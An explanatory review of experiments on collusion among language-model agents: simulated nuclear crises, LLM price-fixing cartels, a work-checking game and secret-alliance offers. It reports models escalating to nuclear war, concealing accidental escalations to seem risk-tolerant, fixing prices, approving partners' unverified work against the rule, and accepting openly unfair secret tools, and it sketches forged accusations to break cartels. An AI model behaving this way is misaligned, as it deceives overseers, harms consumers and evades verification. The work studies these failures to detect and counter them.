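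Models that recognised an escalatory spiral did not always de-escalate. In a game against Gemini, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it de-escalated. Against another copy of itself, Claude wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but then launched an expanded nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would show all its rivals that pressure worked.

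On average, GPT-5.2 predicted less aggression from its opponents than they showed, while Gemini predicted more. But in one game with a deadline, Gemini underestimated GPT-5.2. It noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might conceal a real strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 instead chose to issue a final nuclear warning, which a simulated accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

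These accidents closely resemble the unexplained damage in the shared codebase. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and informed only that model. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions suggested that models consider telling their opponents, but none ever explained that an escalation was unintended. Some reasoned that staying silent helped them because the accident made them appear more willing to take risks.

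Payne reports that opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain others' behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. He gives examples but does not count how often models made this mistake. Claude exceeded its announced intentions in 70% of its mid-level actions, so opponents sometimes had grounds to suspect that an accidental escalation was deliberate.

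An explanation might not have helped, because a model that had attacked on purpose could also have called it an accident. The coding agents' apologies were easier to believe, since an agent could remove its harmful programs and the others could check that they were gone.

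## What holds a price-fixing coalition together and what breaks it

In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, opponents mistook accidental escalations for deliberate ones. Sellers who fix prices can make the same mistake, because a price cut meant to clear old stock looks just like cheating. The damage depends on how the sellers punish cheating.

### How patient the sellers must be

The harshest punishment is the grim trigger, a strategy from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A seller using it keeps its price high until someone undercuts it, then competes forever.

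Let *C* be a seller's profit per period when everyone colludes and *N* its profit when everyone competes. Let *D* be its profit in the one period when it undercuts the others and they have not yet reacted. As before, *γ* is the discount factor.

Colluding for ever is worth *C*/(1 − *γ*). Undercutting brings *D* now and *N* in every later period, which is worth *D* + *γN*/(1 − *γ*). Colluding is at least as good when

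*γ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

The numerator is the gain from cheating once. The denominator is that gain plus *C* − *N*, the amount the cheater loses in each later period. Sellers therefore need more patience when cheating pays well or when a price war costs them little.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use this condition to predict which differences between sellers should weaken collusion. To illustrate the condition, suppose two sellers each pay 2 per unit sold. Each sells 12 − 2*p* + *q* units, where *p* is its own price and *q* is its rival's.

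| | Your price | Rival's price | Your profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 5.33 | 5.33 | 22.2 |
| Both collude | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| You undercut | 5.33 | 7 | 27.8 |
| Your rival undercuts | 7 | 5.33 | 16.7 |

When both sellers charge 5.33, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Their joint profit is highest at 7, the price a monopolist who owned both businesses would charge. Each seller earns 25 per period while both charge 7, 27.8 in a period when it undercuts the other, and 22.2 per period once both return to 5.33. The threshold is (27.8 − 25)/(27.8 − 22.2) = 0.5, so collusion is stable if each seller values the next period's profit at least half as much as this one's.

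This calculation follows Keppo and colleagues in limiting sellers to two prices, the collusive one and the competitive one. If a cheating seller could set any price, it would choose 5.75 and earn 28.1, which would raise the threshold slightly, to 0.53.

The threshold rises further if cheating can go unnoticed. When a rival notices a price cut with probability *r*, the threshold in the example becomes 1/(1 + *r*). It is 0.67 if the rival notices half of all price cuts and 0.8 if it notices a quarter of them.

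### What a false report of cheating would do

The model just described allows for undetected cheating but not for false reports of cheating. As an illustration, not an experimental result, suppose that in each period a false report arrives with probability *f*, both sellers believe it, and it sets off the grim trigger.

Collusion now continues into the next period with probability 1 − *f*, so a seller deciding whether to cheat should discount the future gains from collusion by *γ*(1 − *f*) instead of *γ*. The threshold in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − *f*), and collusion lasts 1/*f* periods on average. The last column of the table shows how much of the extra profit from collusion remains for a seller with a discount factor of 0.95.

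| Chance of a false report per period | Patience needed | Average length of collusion | Extra profit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | No end | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 100 periods | 84% |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 20 periods | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 5 periods | 21% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 2.5 periods | 12% |

False reports undermine collusion mainly by triggering the punishment, and much less by reducing sellers' incentive to collude. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would still prefer colluding to cheating if nearly half of all periods had a false report, but the arrangement would then last only about two periods.

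*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models how a cartel can fall into a price war when nobody has cheated. The firms can see the market price but not how much their rivals produce, and the price also moves with random changes in demand. When it falls far enough, they all compete for a while, even if weak demand was the cause, because ignoring low prices would let cheating go unpunished.

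Price wars in Green and Porter's model are temporary, whereas the grim trigger ends collusion permanently. A shorter punishment lets a cartel recover from false reports but deters cheating less. Suppose the two sellers in the example return to the collusive price after two periods of competition. With a false report in one period out of five, they would collude in five periods out of seven, on average. But they would need a discount factor of at least 0.88 to sustain collusion, compared with 0.625 under the grim trigger.

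One convincing forged report would therefore be enough to break up a cartel whose sellers never forgive. If the sellers do forgive, the forger would have to keep forging reports, and each new one would give the sellers another chance to notice the pattern.

### Language models that avoid price wars

Language-model sellers can collude without being told the advantages. In the first round of Anthropic's pricing game, one seller wrote on the private channel that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the sellers, which all paid the same wholesale price, had agreed on minimum prices.

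Without the channel, the agents could still see a public board that listed everyone's prices, and they matched each other to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion. Matching prices are weak evidence on their own, because sellers with equal costs would also arrive at one price if they competed fiercely, though that price would be close to cost. Telling the two cases apart requires the price level, which Anthropic does not give for these runs.

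In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) measured the prices set by pairs of agents that sold competing products and could communicate only through those prices. The instructions asked each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation, but prices still rose quickly above the competitive level. Small changes in wording affected prices, with agents charging more when the instructions repeated the emphasis on long-run profit than when the instructions pointed out that a lower price can increase sales.

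In their plans, the agents often wrote about avoiding a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's own plans with text about avoiding price wars, taken from other runs. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had the first time. When the replacement text was about undercutting, the agent set a lower price.

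The agents also behaved somewhat like sellers that punish cheating. When one cut its price, the other tended to charge less for the next several periods, with the reduction shrinking over time. This response is far milder than the grim trigger and hard to tell apart from ordinary competition, in which sellers often have to lower their prices when a rival does.

Fish and colleagues report that their main results hold when they add noise to the market and when the agents run on GPT-5.2. But the strength of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but about 5% ended above the monopoly price. When the instructions mentioned undercutting, only 29% ended above the competitive price.

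### Partners that differ in patience or information

Competing businesses will often give their agents different goals and different data. Keppo and colleagues tested how this affects collusion, using agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. In every round, each agent received its own recent prices, sales and profits and, in most conditions, its rivals' prices. It did not have the formula that determined demand. A run ended once the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds at the latest.

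The researchers ran each combination of sellers ten times. With two sellers, the competitive price in this market was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92, or 31% higher.

| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other does not | 7% |
| Large model and smaller model | 21% |
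| Language model and Q-learner | 2% to 8% |

Patient agents had instructions to use a discount factor of 0.95, and short-sighted ones a discount factor of 0, so only the current round's profit counted. Two patient agents set prices almost three-quarters of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience undermine collusion. But the mixed pair's 10% is about halfway between the results for two patient agents and two impatient ones, so one agent's impatience may be enough to explain the drop, without any added effect from the difference between them.

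Under the grim-trigger condition, the drop should have been larger, since a seller with a discount factor of 0 should always cheat. Part of the remaining 10% may not depend on any threat. When a patient seller raises its price, a short-sighted rival can often charge more too, and the patient seller can profit from this.

The pair with unequal data came closer to the theory. In one run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices set its own at $1.60 and kept it there. The better-informed agent first tried a higher price, got no response, and then settled at $1.55, slightly undercutting a rival that would not retaliate. The experiment included no pair in which both agents lacked the data, so the 7% could reflect either the inequality or just the fact that one seller knew less.

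A check with GPT-5-mini was less reassuring. Differences between the agents again lowered prices, but only from 57% above the competitive level for two patient agents to 36% with unequal patience and 42% with unequal data. All three prices are above the monopoly price, so the agents charged more than would have maximized their joint profit. The unequal pairs also charged more than the most successful two-agent cartel in the original study.

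### High prices with no threat behind them

A Q-learner is a learning program that keeps a table estimating how profitable each price will be in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the results. An influential 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues found that two Q-learners trained together arrive at high prices. When the researchers forced one to undercut the other for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to their old prices, which looked like punishment followed by forgiveness.

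Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. They then stopped the programs from learning and tested whether the response was a punishment. First they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which no cartel would want to punish. The rival cut its price anyway in 960 pairs.

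The sellers also returned to high prices regardless of what had disturbed them. Each seller could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so there were 225 possible situations. In 914 of the pairs of sellers, the two ended up at the same prices from every one of those situations.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched the trained sellers with a program that played grim trigger, a strategy that answers any undercutting with a permanent price war. Of 2,048 sellers, 77% undercut the program within four periods, so they had not learned to be deterred by a threat. Against the sellers' own partners, a single price cut would have been unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan of deviation would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. The sellers kept their prices high because they had never tried that plan.

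A false report should have little effect on this kind of cartel. If a Q-learner misread its rival's price once, it might set an odd price in the next period, but in about nine pairs out of ten the sellers would then be certain to return to their earlier pricing. They are much more vulnerable to a change of partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs, the markup over the competitive price shrank by 80%.

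This offers another explanation for the low prices Keppo and colleagues found when they paired a language model with a Q-learner. They attribute those prices to incompatible algorithms, because the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But their Q-learner had trained with a different partner, and the audit suggests that an unfamiliar Q-learner would have disrupted it too. The price ended 2% above the competitive level when their Q-learner could not learn during the game and 8% above when it could. Neither pair settled on a stable price within 1,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues found that rematched Q-learners can rebuild part of their collusion, but only over tens of thousands of periods.

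### Cartels with more members

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers in the market. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Larger groups took longer to settle. Two sellers took 195 rounds, three took 208 and four took 542, while five never settled.

These percentages understate collusion in the larger groups, because they all use the competitive price for two sellers. Competition is stronger with more sellers, so the competitive price falls to $1.37 with three, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The last column of the table corrects for this.

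| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers colluded most successfully, reaching $2.00, exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. Collusion weakened with more than three sellers, but four raised prices by as much as two did, and five still kept them well above the competitive level. The figure for five may be too low, because in runs where prices never settled, the researchers recorded only the lowest price in the final round.

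Keppo and colleagues suggest that the larger groups did worse because the sellers were unsure what the others would do. With three sellers, an agent might write that $2.00 was in line with its competitors, while agents in groups of five wrote about being undercut and a race to the bottom. Uncertainty about the other players is also a problem in larger stag hunts. Lack of patience cannot explain the result, because the agents' instructions set the discount factor at 0.95, and sustaining the monopoly price in this market under the grim trigger requires only about 0.39 with two sellers and 0.62 with five.

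A newcomer that does not share the other sellers' habits can also do disproportionate harm to a coalition. When Garra added an extra seller, which the paper calls a random entrant, to pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, prices fell below the competitive level for a market with such an entrant. Adding the entrant had a stronger effect than warning the agents or making them pay expected damages.

### Mixing models, and who gains from it

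Different businesses may also run their agents on different models. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter one still reached prices 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as two agents of equal size, although they took more than twice as long to settle.

A fixed reference point can make up for a difference in ability between models. In one run, a larger model led and a smaller one followed. The larger model held its price near $1.82 for more than 300 rounds and changed it only 48 times, while the smaller one made 83 changes before it settled on a similar price. The larger model then cut its price to $1.75, slightly below the smaller model's, to win more of the customers without provoking a price war.

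In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested mixtures of the cheapest models from each of four companies in a market with four sellers. When all four sellers ran on the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

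Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. A market's stability depended on its most erratic seller, and two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling.

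In the mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, whereas a seller following the grim trigger would have responded every time. These cartels survived a fair amount of cheating because Gemini, their most tolerant member, usually didn't retaliate.

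Such tolerance would also protect a cartel from false reports. If Gemini rarely reacts to a real price cut it can see, it may not react to a rumour of one either. Sellers can also keep colluding when collusion is no longer profitable, as the next section discusses.

### Identical agents that defect together

Copies of one model have an advantage in collusion because each can predict the others well. They can also all stop colluding at once, as Anthropic's agents did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma described in the first section.

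Anthropic attributes this to how little its agents vary. In a software project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents sharing a queue for computing jobs all tried to get ahead by requesting a turn up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

If the agents in the prisoner's dilemma knew which round was the last, they may also have defected together because they all reasoned backwards from it, as Chupilkin's agents did.

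When every seller cheats at once, none gains. In the worked example, a lone cheat earns 27.8, but two sellers that cut their prices in the same period earn only 22.2 each, less than the 25 each earned before. An agent that expected its copies to do whatever it did would therefore have no reason to cheat. Some of the models in the similarity experiments by Kundu and colleagues seem to have reasoned this way. The agents in Anthropic's game evidently did not, or did not do so for long enough.

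Similarity between sellers also changes the effect of a forged accusation. Suppose eight sellers read the same one, each has a 10% chance of acting on it, and one price cut is enough to start a price war. The chance that at least one acts is 57% (1 − 0.9⁸) if they decide independently, but only 10% if they are copies that always decide alike. A cartel of copies would therefore survive most forgeries, but a successful one would turn all eight sellers against each other at once. A forger with access to the same model could test different wordings in private until one worked.

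Agents at work will vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. Anthropic still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### The untested case of a false accusation

None of these studies tested the effect of a false accusation on sellers that were already colluding. Fish and colleagues came closest, since they changed an agent's prices by replacing the plans in its memory, but they told it nothing false about its rival. Keppo and colleagues started their sellers with different goals or data, so their results mostly show which cartels fail to form. A cartel that has held its prices for hundreds of rounds may be harder to break than one that is just starting.

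A direct test would let a group of agents settle at a high price and then insert a message saying that one of them had secretly undercut the others. Some groups would get a neutral message of the same length instead, and in others one seller would actually cut its price. The comparison would show whether the agents retaliate against an accusation as they do against an actual price cut, how long the price war lasts, and whether they target the accused or lower their prices for everyone.

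The accusation would have to be about something the other sellers can't easily check. On a public board like the one in Anthropic's game, every agent can see that the accused is still charging the agreed price. A claim that the accused gives secret discounts to large customers would be harder to refute, because a seller could be expected to deny it whether or not it was true.

An agent that sees only its own sales, like the less informed seller in the unequal pair, would be easier to mislead. It could not check a report about its rival's prices, and it might take a random fall in its own sales as confirmation. A true accusation could have a similar effect if a cartel member had a reason to make one. Leniency programmes are meant to provide that reason by rewarding the first member to report the others.

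## Collusion that outlasts its reward and its members

Sellers in a cartel can be tempted to undercut one another, which makes their collusion fragile. Agents that check each other's work may face no such temptation. If a partner's work is usually correct, an agent that approves it without checking will usually be right, and it gains nothing by refusing to collude.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs of agents develop a habit of colluding and then removed what might be sustaining it: the reward, one of the partners, the agents' memories, and the obstacle that made proper checking impossible.

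### A rule the agents could not satisfy

The study uses a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed to observe how collusion emerges. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes. In each one, both test a short program against its specification and record whether it has a bug. They then send each other two messages of up to 200 characters and decide whether to accept or reject each other's work.

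The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only if it has received the complete log of the partner's tool calls. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit into the messages, so an agent that obeys the rules has to reject everything. But the reward favours accepting, because a verdict earns 10 points if it matches whether the partner's work was correct, and most of the work is correct.

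In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate the incentive for a longer version of the game. If the partner's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*), so accepting pays better whenever *p* is above 1/2. The Qwen model they tested got about 87% of its tasks right, so accepting its work would earn about 8.7 points on average and rejecting it about 1.3.

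Agents at first follow the rule and reject work that lacks the raw log. They then learn from a review that the work was correct, and write a private reflection that stays in their memory. After a few such episodes, one agent wrote that it "shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted such work. In the records that Shi, Zhang and Yang published, 98 of 100 Qwen agents wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first accepted work without the log.

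Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept. Two agents that separately learned that accepting is rewarded would meet this definition without any agreement between them. Only 9 of the 45 pairs in the study made an explicit agreement. In one of those pairs, a Gemini agent wrote "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable".

### Resuming from a saved history

Once a pair had accepted each other's work in two episodes, Cahyono saved its history. He then resumed the game from that point several times, changing one thing each time. Since every change started from the same partnership, a difference between two conditions could not be due to some pairs having colluded more firmly than others. The study used 15 saved histories from each of three models and 1,325 runs, most of them five episodes long.

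The table shows how often both agents accepted after the change.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The notice said that rewards had ended and that the verification rules had not changed. Only GPT-6-Luna colluded noticeably less after reading it, and in just 8 of its 15 histories, so even that drop may be due to chance. One Gemini agent wrote that it was "torn" now that there were no rewards, and then accepted. But the reward was necessary to start the collusion, since pairs that played ten episodes without a reward never colluded.

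The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted work without the log, which mostly cancelled the reward. Accepting correct work then earned a net 0 points, the same as rejecting it. Rejecting was better only when the work was faulty, so an agent that kept accepting would rarely have seen evidence that it should change. The audit message added the explanation that the agent had broken the verdict policy. This reduced collusion in all 15 histories with GPT-6-Luna, but the other two models mostly kept colluding.

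### Replacing one partner

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory but keeping its name. When the reward stopped at the same time, the new agent never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded again. The agent that kept its memory still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

Collusion often returned when the reward continued. The table below shows how many pairs accepted each other's work in at least two of the next five episodes.

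| | One agent kept its memory | Both agents were new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Even when the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new.

The evidence that the experienced agent recruited the newcomer is thin. GPT-6-Luna newcomers accepted in 40% of their verdicts beside an experienced agent and in 31% when both agents were new, but this difference was not consistent across histories. For DeepSeek, both figures were 79%. Only Gemini newcomers clearly accepted more often beside an experienced partner of the same model, at 49% against 22%. Collusion returned faster mainly because only one agent still had to learn that accepting is rewarded.

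### What the agents had to forget

Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every history, but deleting only part of them usually did not. The figures below are again the share of episodes in which both agents accepted, this time after the reward stopped without notice.

| Deleted from both memories | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
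| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents usually loosened the rule in their reflections before they first broke it, but deleting the reflections afterwards made little difference. By then the other records also showed that summaries had been good enough. When the messages were deleted, Gemini pairs that had made an explicit agreement still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, compared with 11 of 50 for the other Gemini pairs. The agreements may have survived in other parts of memory, such as the reasons the agents gave for their verdicts.

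A small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that this model keeps colluding after the reward stops only while it can still read about the reward. After the reward stopped, agents with their full history colluded in 18 of the first 25 episodes and 18 of the next 25. Agents that could recall only the last five episodes colluded in 6 of the first 25 and none of the next 25. Their collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, even though they had colluded without a reward in the meantime.

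In *The Memory Curse*, longer memories held records of past defections and eroded cooperation. The memories here held records of approvals that had turned out well.

### Repairing the channel

Cahyono also lifted the character limit that had made the rule impossible to follow and announced the change in a notice. The experimenter planted faults in Bob's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, both involving Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

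Cahyono concludes that removing the cause ends collusion immediately. The result does show that these agents used the full log once they received it, and that they were not just repeating the word "accept". It is weaker evidence that they would have insisted on a log if Bob had sent only a summary.

Luo and colleagues give some reason for doubt. In games where the agents could send complete logs from the start, their untrained Qwen model still accepted work without a complete log in 47.5% of its verdicts. Under a more lenient check, which compared only letters and digits, the figure was 35%. An operator who repairs a channel should therefore also check that the agents use it.

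### Habit or loyalty

An agent that keeps approving its partner's work may be loyal to that partner, or it may have learned that summaries are good enough no matter who sends them. Several results favour the second explanation.

In one test, Cahyono told the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that its partner was new and remembered nothing. The agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts, the same rate as without the announcement, and none of the 146 reasons it gave mentioned the change. Luo and colleagues paired their untrained model with a copy trained to follow the rule. The trained copy accepted work without the log 8.5% of the time. The untrained agent accepted such work in 69.0% of its verdicts, about as often as when paired with another untrained agent (72.5%). It did not retaliate for its partner's refusals, though these usually lost both agents points.

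The most direct test of loyalty was whether GPT-6-Luna agents would lie for a partner. An auditor asked each agent whether it had received the complete log, and its partner lost 10 points if it honestly answered "no". The colluding agents had accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, but none of them lied. In another experiment, Bob admitted that two of his tests had failed and asked Alice to accept his work anyway, since he had accepted hers. She accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

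In one contrary finding, agents accepted less often when paired with a newcomer than with their old partner. The rate fell from 88% to 73% for GPT-6-Luna and from 100% to 56% for Gemini. The agents may have been loyal to their old partners, or they may have accepted less often because newcomers' messages reminded them of the rule.

The study is small and recent, and it has one author. Its main results all come from one kind of task, and it used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, which may be the pairs least likely to stop. In a test with GPT-6-Luna on database searches, agents kept colluding in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward ended without an announcement, but in only 1 of 25 when the end was announced. The finding that agents keep colluding after an announcement may not extend to other tasks.

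### Accepting an openly unfair advantage

The pairs in the checking game drifted into collusion because an impossible rule clashed with their reward, but other coalitions start with an offer. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a private message channel or a secret strategic hint in two four-player games. One was a card game of bluffing, and the other was a competition for apples beside a river that someone has to keep clean. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Agents could refuse without penalty.

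Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Some did so mainly because their instructions told them to maximise survival and points. Without those instructions, GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, but its acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every openly unfair offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an offer labelled unfair may still accept the same capability without the label. However, the neutral wording left out the information that made the offer objectionable, so the models may have failed to notice the unfairness rather than decided to tolerate it.

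Models willing to join an alliance did not always form one. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer of a hint, but they nearly always chose Claude as their partner, and Claude refused. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an active alliance.

The setting probably encouraged agents to accept the tool. Bluffing is part of the card game, and an agent might reasonably treat a tool offered during play as permitted. The hints also included instructions, such as not to challenge a partner's suspected bluff, so an agent that followed them was carrying out someone else's plan for collusion.

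### Plans that agents do not carry out

Agents may also discuss a coalition without gaining from it. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents shared tasks, such as dividing up software tickets according to each agent's skills and available time. In some groups, they opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without suggesting that the pair collude, and compared the results with groups that had only a public channel.

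The researchers measured the agents' messages and actions separately. Another language model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. For the actions, the researchers calculated how much more each agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if it missed out on less than the other agents did.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the average collusion rating by 0.51. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as one would expect by chance. GPT-4.1 mini showed a significant increase in a larger follow-up, but the researchers had selected that model because its first result was high.

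Even the agents' talk was mild; in one private message, an agent claimed a task that suited its skills and proposed avoiding duplicates, which is ordinary teamwork. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to plan, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

Explicit instructions to maximise the pair's joint reward had a larger effect, increasing the pair's advantage in 15 of the 19 models. But some agents still failed to carry out their plans, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Even when Kimi-K2 agents could choose before everyone else, they did not take the better tasks available and gained little.

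This failure may reflect how much coordination the task requires. To claim the best tickets, two agents have to work out a joint plan and both follow it, whereas in the checking game each agent can approve its partner's work without a plan.

### When no member gains by leaving

Game theorists call a division into groups Nash-stable if no member would rather switch groups or work alone while the others stay put. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested how often language models reach such a division. Six agents, two running on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, formed teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, each agent said whether it wanted to switch teams.

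The groups reached a stable division in 41.8% of episodes when the prompt only asked for a preference, 58.4% when it asked the agents to reason step by step, and 73.2% when it led them through each team's skills, overlaps and coordination costs. Stability rose with consistency, meaning how often an agent gave the same answer to a repeated question. One unstable episode never settled because an agent kept joining and leaving the same team. The test used 2024 models and stated preferences, but the result suggests that some coalitions break up because their members are erratic, even when no member has turned against another.

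The same definition shows how the checking pairs differ from a cartel. In the earlier pricing example, only the threat of a price war kept a seller from undercutting its partner. An agent in the checking game earns about 8.7 points by accepting and 1.3 by rejecting, whatever its partner does, so it needs no threat to make it accept, at least while the reward lasts. After the reward stops, it gains nothing by accepting or rejecting and can base its choice only on the rule and its own record.

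### Threats and habits

A coalition that depends on mutual threats, as a cartel can, should break when its members stop trusting each other, but one that rests on a shared habit may survive. Alice earns the same reward for her verdict whether or not Bob is loyal, so a rumour that he has betrayed her gives her no reason to start rejecting his work.

A rumour that Bob's work is poor might lead Alice to reject it, even if a rumour about his loyalty would not. If she came to think that fewer than half of his answers were correct, rejecting them would earn her more reward. Her response when Bob admitted to failed tests fits this prediction, but she might give less weight to a stranger's accusation.

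The difference depends on what sustains the coalition, not on whether its members set prices or check work. The Q-learning sellers in the previous section also kept their prices high without relying on threats. Work-checking agents could come to depend on threats too, for example if each could report the other to an operator.

This contrast is inferred from separate experiments, none of which tested it directly. Researchers could test it fairly easily by resuming each colluding pair from its saved history with one of three messages of equal length in Alice's memory: that Bob had secretly reported her, that most of Bob's recent answers were wrong, or something neutral. If the pair depends on habit, the report of betrayal should change little and the report of bad work should change a lot. For comparison, researchers could run the false-accusation test proposed for cartels in the previous section,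 where the accusation should have a much larger effect if the cartel depends on threats.

The pricing half would be harder to set up. Cahyono tried to save and resume markets with two GPT-6-Luna sellers, but new sellers started above the monopoly price. Replacing a colluding seller pushed prices up, so the trial could not show whether collusion had ended or changed form. A usable market would need sellers that compete at first and learn to collude later, just as new agents in the checking game start by rejecting.

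## Breaking collusion on purpose

Competition authorities break up cartels by giving members a reason to betray each other. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess and hand over evidence escapes punishment, while the rest pay fines. Each member then has to consider that another may already be talking to the authority.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the European truck cartel as an example. In 2016 the European Commission fined manufacturers €2.93 billion for coordinating their prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got reductions that depended on how early and how fully they had cooperated. In the United States, the first firm to confess is safe from criminal prosecution, and some schemes also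 pay individual informers a share of the fines.

Immunity makes a cartel fragile by sparing an informer punishment, but a reward can make the cartel impossible to sustain by leaving the informer better off than if it had kept colluding.

### How large a reward has to be

Suppose two agents are colluding and either can report the other. An agent that reports receives a reward *R*, and an agent that is reported pays a fine of 10. If both report, only the first gets the reward, and each is equally likely to be first. The table shows one agent's average payoff.

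| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 6 | −10 |
| You report | *R* | (*R* − 10)/2 |

If *R* is 8, the authority has put the agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by reporting, whatever its partner does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the partner stays silent, and −1 instead of −10 if the partner reports. Both therefore report and average −1 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had stayed silent.

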